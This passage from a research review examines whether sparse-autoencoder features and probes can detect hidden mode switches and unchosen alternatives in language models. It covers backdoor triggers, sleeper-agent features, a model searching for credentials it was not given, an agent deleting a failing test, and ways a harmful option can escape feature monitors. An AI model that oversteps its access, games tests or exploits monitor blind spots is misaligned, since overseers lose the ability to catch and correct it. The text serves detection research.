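Some of the perfect detectors may just recognise the trigger phrase. The comparison doesn't include similar phrases that have no effect, so it doesn't show whether a feature responds to the words or to the switch. Features in the last layer seemed to reflect a choice of language that the model had already made. The best French feature there was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activity was on triggered prompts, and removing the selected features didn't reduce the amount of French.

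Stopping a switch was also easier than causing one. Steering with a single residual-stream feature could turn an English prompt into French 89 per cent of the time, but this almost never worked for German with SAEs trained on extra examples of the triggers. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to be enough. Failing to induce a mode by steering with a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature plays no part in that mode.

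Removing one feature may also fail to stop a behaviour. In the sleeper-agent experiment, zeroing the main feature did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did. In the open-weight persona study, removing ten features reduced misaligned answers significantly without eliminating them.

In a session where Claude Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it hadn't been given, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Anthropic found that weakening this feature reduced the searching, but so did strengthening it, because the model then recognised the task as unsafe and refused. A rise in such a feature's activity could therefore come before either misbehaviour or a refusal, and comparing firing rates wouldn't show which.

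### Coordination and persistence

A switch of mode should usually affect several features at once. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on obviously wrong advice had stronger features for sarcasm and gave more satirical or absurd answers, while those trained on subtly wrong advice had a stronger feature for understatement. A pattern across features can therefore reveal more about how a model has changed than any single feature, although this comparison used only one training run for each dataset.

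A format wrapper also moves many features in a consistent direction, so a coordinated change does not by itself show that the model has switched mode. The change must also differ from the one that harmless wrappers produce on the same prompts. Researchers could measure the wrapper's effect first, then check how much of a suspected switch remains after subtracting it.

A feature that stays active over many tokens is less likely to be reacting to a single word. If a feature were active on a random 10 per cent of tokens, it would be active on five in a row only once in 100,000 tries. Real text is not random, however, and features for a topic or a writing style also stay active for long passages. Many of the persona features were similarly persistent, and the individual words that activated them often had no obvious connection with their labels.

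Researchers could separate a lasting mode from lasting differences in wording by giving the model the same continuation after a trigger and after a harmless phrase, then comparing the features several sentences later. Any remaining difference couldn't come from the recent text, but it might only record that the trigger appeared earlier. Researchers would therefore also need to remove the features that differ and check that normal behaviour returns. Ideally, removing them would not change behaviour on prompts without the trigger. Not every feature involved has to stay active, because one that recognises the trigger may be active for a single token while others maintain the new behaviour.

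### Switches that leave little trace

A model can switch mode without activating unusual features. Earlier work on Gaperon found that the triggers redirect parts of the model that already handle French and German, rather than using a separate mechanism. By the end of the process, the features look much like those for ordinary French text. Their appearance after an English prompt is unusual, but a comparison of overall firing rates would miss it if the data already contained plenty of French.

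A faulty rule for arithmetic could be even harder to find. Features for the digits, the plus sign and the answer might activate equally often and equally strongly under the correct and faulty methods, with later layers only using them differently. Anthropic found a related problem in Claude Mythos Preview. The effects of individual features often changed during training, and Anthropic found no clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity had changed. A feature's effect may therefore change even if it is active as often as before.

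Averages can also hide rare switches. Suppose a model switches mode on one prompt in 1,000, and a feature is active on 10 per cent of normal prompts but 90 per cent of those where the model switches. The feature's overall rate rises from 10 to 10.08 per cent. A study would need about 2.2 million prompts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this rise with a single test at the 5 per cent level. Looking for small groups of unusual prompts would work better than comparing averages.

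Finally, the signal may lie outside the SAE's features. Antoun and colleagues trained some SAEs on data without any triggers, as an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to. These SAEs still learned features that could make the model switch language, with success rates of 91 per cent for French and 93 per cent for German. But when the SAEs' reconstructions replaced the real activations, the triggers produced French only 16 per cent of the time and never produced German. Unless the reconstructions damaged the activations in some general way, most of the information that carried the switch was in the reconstruction error, which a comparison of features would miss.

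## Do features show alternatives the model computed but did not choose?

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and a feature labelled "Sydney" is active just before the answer. The model may have computed "Sydney" as a possible answer but not chosen it. Or the feature may be active because Sydney comes up in a lot of text about Australia, in which case it might also be active on a question about Australian rainfall. The label is accurate either way, but the feature is a trace of a computed alternative only in the first case.

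There is good evidence that language models can represent more than one possible continuation at a time, but much less evidence that they work out a particular option, compare it with others and reject it.

### Three explanations for a readable alternative

In *Before the Choice* (2026), Sion gives three reasons why researchers might be able to read an unchosen option from a model's activations. The activations may encode relations in the situation, such as which cities are in Australia, and this makes the option readable too. The model may have assembled the option and its consequences while deciding. Or the tool that reads the activations may have supplied the missing step. More than one of these can be true.

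The risk that the tool, rather than the model, computes the alternative applies mainly to probes, which learn from labelled examples and can learn to solve part of the task. An SAE learns without labels, so it has less opportunity to do this. But a researcher who searches 65,536 features for one that matches the unchosen answer also adds information. If each feature has a one-in-1,000 chance of matching by luck, about 66 would match on average.

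Sion proposes four kinds of test, each of which supports a different claim.

| Test | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Change the unchosen option while the choice stays the same | The signal follows the alternative |
| Try to recover the alternative from the prompt, the chosen answer or the list of candidates | These simpler sources don't explain the signal |
| Vary how much searching the task requires, and look for matching changes inside the model | The model assembles the alternative in a particular way |
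| Change the representation of the alternative and measure the effect on the choice | The model uses the alternative in choosing |

When a method finds no alternative, it should also be tested on something known to be in the activations. If it can't find that either, its failure to find an alternative isn't evidence that the model didn't compute one.

### The branch not taken

Sion applied the first two tests to Gemma 4 31B, using probes rather than SAE features. Each prompt described a small maze as a list of rules, with a reward at the end of each branch, and the model had to answer A or B. Sion used a probe on the activation at the last token before the answer to try to identify a state two steps along the branch the model didn't take.

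Even choosing what to look for was difficult. Sion's first target was the final state of the unchosen branch, but in all 300 pilot mazes this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by comparing the rewards, without any information about the routes.

With the new target, the probe counted as correct only if it was right on both mazes in a pair that differed in the unchosen branch. It was right on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, no better than guessing twice among six candidates (2.8 per cent). A simple classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, was right on 19.5 per cent.

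The probe was at least partly at fault, since it couldn't reliably identify even states printed in the prompt. It represented each candidate state by the model's input embeddings for its name, which carry no information about the maze. When Sion instead used the activations the candidates produced in context, accuracy on pairs rose to about 69 per cent. But there were only two possible states at that depth, one on each branch, and a method that identified the state on the chosen branch and picked the other one scored 82 per cent. The probe could therefore have found the state on the unchosen branch by identifying the one on the chosen branch and ruling it out.

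Sion then redesigned the mazes to make elimination useless. The unchosen branch split in two, with one path leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Sion paired each maze with one in which the two paths swapped roles but the model's choice and the list of candidates stayed the same. Sion also put the rules that differed between the two mazes after the candidates in the prompt, so the candidates' activations were identical in both. A method that used only the choice and the candidates would have to give the same answer for both mazes and would be right exactly half the time.

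The probe was right about the unchosen branch 52.1 per cent of the time, consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). This time it had passed its checks, identifying the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6 per cent of the time and the correct continuation of that branch 75.6 per cent of the time. When the rules that differed came before the candidates in the prompt, its accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70.3 per cent. In a follow-up analysis of these pairs, a method that used only the candidates' activations scored 44.5 per cent, and the best of three simpler methods scored 51.7 per cent. The signal therefore seems to depend on combining the candidates' activations with the activation just before the answer, though the analysis doesn't isolate what that activation carries on its own.

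These later results are exploratory, and the 95 per cent interval for the main one runs from 48.0 to 55.7 per cent, so the test could have missed a weak signal. The task may also explain the result, because to choose between A and B the model needs the value of the best reward on each branch but not the path to it. In the original mazes, a probe could read the difference between the two branches' rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. A model could therefore compute an alternative's value without keeping a record of its contents, in which case no feature for the alternative would be active when the model chose.

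### Two readings of one sentence

Ambiguous sentences provide some of the most direct SAE evidence. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards one structure and then turn out to have another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" expect a comma next, because they take the bill to be what the politician signed. But the next word could be "was", in which case the politician signed something unspecified and the bill is the subject of a new clause.

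They used two small models, mainly Pythia-70M, and estimated how much each SAE feature affected the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. This gave 65 features for one type of sentence and 155 for another, which they labelled by hand. Many of the early-layer features detected single words such as "the". Later layers had features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses, which distinguish the two readings.

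On the ambiguous sentences, mean activations for the features of both readings ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and over half the features for each reading were active. The mean activations alone don't show that any single sentence activated both sets, since they would look much the same if half the sentences activated only one set and half only the other. In that case, however, the two shares of active features could add up to no more than 100 per cent. Both shares are above 50 per cent, so if they are averages over sentences, at least some sentences activated features for both readings.

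The features also affected the output. For the sentence about the bill, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to a high value and the object features to zero at the final noun. They also raised the end-of-clause features at the verb. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. A probe trained to recover grammatical structure also gave both readings some probability in every layer except the last, where it worked poorly.

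The features concern the grammatical role of a particular noun, and changing them shifts the preferred reading, which is good evidence that they are not merely associated with the topic. It is weaker evidence that the model compares alternatives. The model has to assign a probability to every possible next token, and both a comma and "was" are possible, so having features for both readings active may simply be how it spreads its prediction. One of the end-of-clause features was active only where the clause could have ended, given the text so far, whether or not it did end there, so it seems to track a possibility rather than a decision. The sentence is also still open, so the model has not yet rejected either reading.

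Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. Their results show that the model represents both readings, but not that any part of it recognises that they conflict. The sets of features were also incomplete. They scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other, on a measure where 1 means that the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly.

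Gemma-2-2B could usually answer questions about the completed sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". But the features that most affected its answers had almost no overlap with those that had distinguished the readings, and changing the earlier features had little effect on the answers. An alternative that was active at one point in a text may therefore not affect what the model does a few tokens later.

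### Rhymes chosen in advance

When completing a rhyming poem, the model does settle on one option. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

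Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" much more often. It also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green", even though that didn't rhyme. The same changes at other positions had no effect, which suggests that the model used the features at the line break to choose the ending.

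These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, not an SAE. Both use a sparse list of active features, but they learn to predict different things:

SAE: Dz ≈ x

transcoder: Dz ≈ F(x)

Here x is the input, z is the list of feature strengths computed from it, and F is a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. An SAE reconstructs its input activation, while a transcoder predicts the feed-forward layer's output from that activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed from the activation at one layer can also help predict the output of every later feed-forward layer.

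An active SAE feature therefore describes what is in the activation, whatever put it there. An active transcoder feature represents something the feed-forward layers are adding at that token, so it is closer to evidence of computation done there. It could still reflect association, because a feed-forward layer could add words that merely tend to go with "grab it". The interventions are better evidence. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the whole line, which shows that the model used it as a plan.

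The evidence that the model computed "habit" as an alternative is a little weaker. Features for "habit" were active before the model wrote the line, and the model used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But "grab it" was still in the prompt, so the model could have found "habit" afresh while writing the line. Suppressing both words at the line break would help to show whether the model was using the "habit" it had prepared in advance. If "habit" then became much rarer than when only "rabbit" was suppressed, it probably was.

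### Planning in other models

The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of a few examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They avoided transcoders and SAEs because a cross-layer transcoder takes days to train even for a modest-sized model.

To steer from a rhyme with "sick" to a rhyme with "pain", they took the difference between the average activations for groups of first lines with each ending, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then used the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

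To test whether the rest of the line also changed, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", for example, the model has no rhyme to follow, so if it supplies "trick", the preceding words must have made that word likely. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They supplied the new rhyme after steered lines about as reliably as they supplied the original rhyme after ordinary lines.

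The researchers got a similar result when they wrote questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered from one noun towards the other at the end of the question. This changed how often the models wrote "an" or "a", which they have to choose before writing the noun.

These experiments show that information about a later word can influence earlier ones, but they are weak evidence about unchosen alternatives. If steering makes a model rhyme with "pain", "pain" may not have been a candidate before the steering, just as "green" was not a sensible candidate in the carrot poem. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in lower layers, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Changing the last word's activation may change the sound that the second line has to match, before the model has picked a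 rhyme.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, under which the same representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier text that makes that word possible. By this standard, some models plan in simple cases. For example, features for a word such as "accountant" cause them to write "an" instead of "a", and ablating those features changes the output. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. This is compatible with the results from the 23 models, because a model can represent the sound it needs without having chosen a word or planned the text leading to it. For anomaly detection, this short planning range means that a feature for a later outcome may often appear only shortly before the outcome.

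### An unused path and a decoy

The poem and sentence experiments all start with particular features. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead measured how much, on average, a model's activations reveal about an alternative. They trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture to write a path from node 1 to node 2 in a network of numbered nodes. The prompt lists the connections between nodes in random order.

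Every network had two correct paths and at least one decoy, a path of the same length that also started at node 1 but ended somewhere else. The paths shared no intermediate nodes. When the model gave one correct path, the other was an alternative it could have given. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared how much information the activations carried about this unused path with how much they carried about the decoy.

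The activations for a single short-path prompt contain about 590,000 numbers, far too many for a direct estimate. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress them into one of 256 codes, each with its own vector in a learned codebook. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that vector alone. Unlike an SAE's codebook, this one assigns exactly one entry to the whole prompt, and the researchers don't treat the entries as meaningful but use them only to measure how closely two things are related.

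If A is the code for the activations and B is the code for a path, their mutual information is

I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

This is the average number of bits that one code reveals about the other. The final score is a ratio:

I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy)

A ratio of 1 means the activations contain no more information about the unused path than about a path that leads nowhere. The table shows the ratios, and how often the models found a correct path, for models trained to predict one token at a time and models trained to predict several at a time.

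| | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations carried more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The decoy also controls for elimination, because knowing which nodes are on the chosen path rules them out for both other paths and should help equally with each. The compression network was trained only to reconstruct activations, so it had no labels from which to learn the answer.

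The ratio doesn't show how much information there was. Suppose that there are only two possible codes for each path, both equally common. If the activations allow us to guess the code for the unused path correctly 80 per cent of the time and the code for the decoy 60 per cent of the time, they carry 0.278 and 0.029 bits, for a ratio of 9.6. Success rates of 55 and 51.6 per cent give nearly the same ratio, although the activations are then almost useless for guessing either path. (Estimates from small samples also tend to add the same amount to both quantities, which pulls the ratio towards 1.)

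A bigger problem is that the unused path's last intermediate node appears next to node 2, the goal, in the prompt, while no node on the decoy does. A model that merely recorded which nodes are next to the goal would carry more information about the unused path than about the decoy, without having found that path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did find that, on short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node of the path the model went on to write than about the first, and they suggest that the model works backwards from the goal.

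This could also help explain why the ratio is so much lower for long paths. A short path has two intermediate nodes, so half of them are next to the goal, but a long path has four. For long paths, the researchers measured the information about each node separately and took the average. If three of the four nodes were no easier to read than those of the decoy, the fourth would need to carry only 2.8 times as much information to give a ratio of 1.45:

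(1 + 1 + 1 + 2.8) / 4 = 1.45

For the other ratio, 1.82, it would need to carry about 4.3 times as much. Reporting the result for each node would show whether the activations contain a path or only its end. A better decoy would include a node next to the goal but lack an earlier connection.

The ratios are therefore reasonable evidence that the model distinguishes parts of a valid alternative from parts of an invalid one. They don't show whether the model recorded relations between nodes or assembled a second route. Because they are averages over many prompts, they also can't show whether the model had an alternative available in a particular case, which someone investigating an alarm would need to know.

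### Tests that would separate the explanations

Suppressing the chosen option always lets some alternative take over, as "habit" did, so this result alone does not show that the model had prepared that alternative as a fallback. Suppose a model recommends one of three ways to travel, with probabilities of 0.90 for the train, 0.06 for the coach and 0.04 for the plane. If we rule out the train at the output, the other two probabilities rise to 0.60 and 0.40 because they have to sum to 1. The coach becomes the most likely recommendation even if the model did nothing to prepare it.

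A more informative test is to suppress the train features at an earlier layer, with and without also ablating the coach feature. The hypothetical probabilities of recommending the coach are as follows.

| | Coach feature intact | Coach feature ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Train features intact | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Train features suppressed | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Here the coach feature makes almost no difference while the model favours the train, but a large difference once the train is removed. Ablating only the coach feature would not have revealed this. If the bottom-right figure were 0.58 instead, the coach feature would have little to do with the model choosing the coach and might only reflect the topic.

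Even the pattern in the table doesn't prove that the model evaluated the coach. The feature might only indicate that the prompt mentions coaches, which the model must represent before it can recommend one. The next step is to vary how good the alternative is while keeping the choice and the number of times the prompt mentions the alternative the same.

Suppose the train costs £40 and the coach £55. Under one set of rules, travelling with a suitcase adds £10 to the coach fare. Under another, it earns a £10 discount on the coach. The train is cheapest in every case. Adding a suitcase should weaken a feature that tracks how good an option the coach is under the first set of rules and strengthen it under the second, while a feature that responds to the word "suitcase" should move in the same direction both times. If the coach feature's strength doesn't change, the model may still have considered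 the coach, but that feature gives no evidence that it compared the fares.

To control for association, researchers could use the same text with a task that involves no choice, such as copying out the fares. Any activity in the coach feature during that task must come from reading about coaches. Any additional activity when the model has to recommend something is more likely to reflect the decision. Researchers would also need at least three options, because with only two, identifying the chosen option also identifies the other.

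Sion originally scored the probe on pairs of prompts, counting a success only when it was right about both, and assumed that this would happen by chance 25 per cent of the time. But the correct answers in each pair were opposites, so a probe with no useful information that always gave opposite answers would be right about both half the time. In a simulation of this situation, the original rule gave a false positive every time. Scoring each maze separately, with chance at 50 per cent, fixed the problem.

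Finally, the researchers need to know whether the alternative affects the model's choice. When two options are close, ablating the feature for the weaker one should make the model more confident in the stronger one. Suppose the train costs £40 and the coach £42, and the model recommends the train with a probability of 0.6. If ablating the coach feature raises this to 0.9, but ablating a similarly strong feature for an unavailable mode of transport leaves it at 0.6, the coach was probably competing with the train rather than being mentioned only in passing.

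### Options that the model rejects

For anomaly detection, the most important alternatives are harmful ones. Suppose a programming agent has to fix code that fails a test, and a feature for deleting the test becomes active. The agent may be about to delete the test, but it may also have considered and rejected doing so, or have read an instruction not to. The feature's activation alone is therefore weak evidence that the agent intends to delete the test.

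How weak it is depends on how often the feature is active when the agent behaves well. Suppose that the agent deletes the test in 2 per cent of sessions like this one. If the feature is active in 90 per cent of those sessions and in 60 per cent of the rest, seeing it active raises the probability of deletion only from 2 to about 3 per cent:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03

None of these studies looked at harmful actions, for which the figures could be better or worse. But trusted data for a detector should include sessions in which the agent had an opportunity to misbehave and didn't take it. Otherwise, the detector may treat every opportunity the agent passes up as an anomaly.

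An investigator can learn more by ablating the feature at the point where the agent decides what to do. If deletion becomes less likely, the feature was contributing to it, while if deletion becomes more likely, the feature may have been helping the agent recognise and avoid a bad option. In Claude Mythos Preview, strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model refuse, which reduced the search for credentials, so both directions need testing. Permanently suppressing such a feature as a precaution could remove part of what keeps the model from misbehaving.

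An inactive feature doesn't prove that the model ignored an alternative, either. In Sion's redesigned mazes, Gemma chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time, although the probe found no sign of the unchosen route when it chose. An agent could likewise weigh a harmful option without leaving a trace in the features a monitor checks, especially if it keeps only an estimate of how well the option would work.
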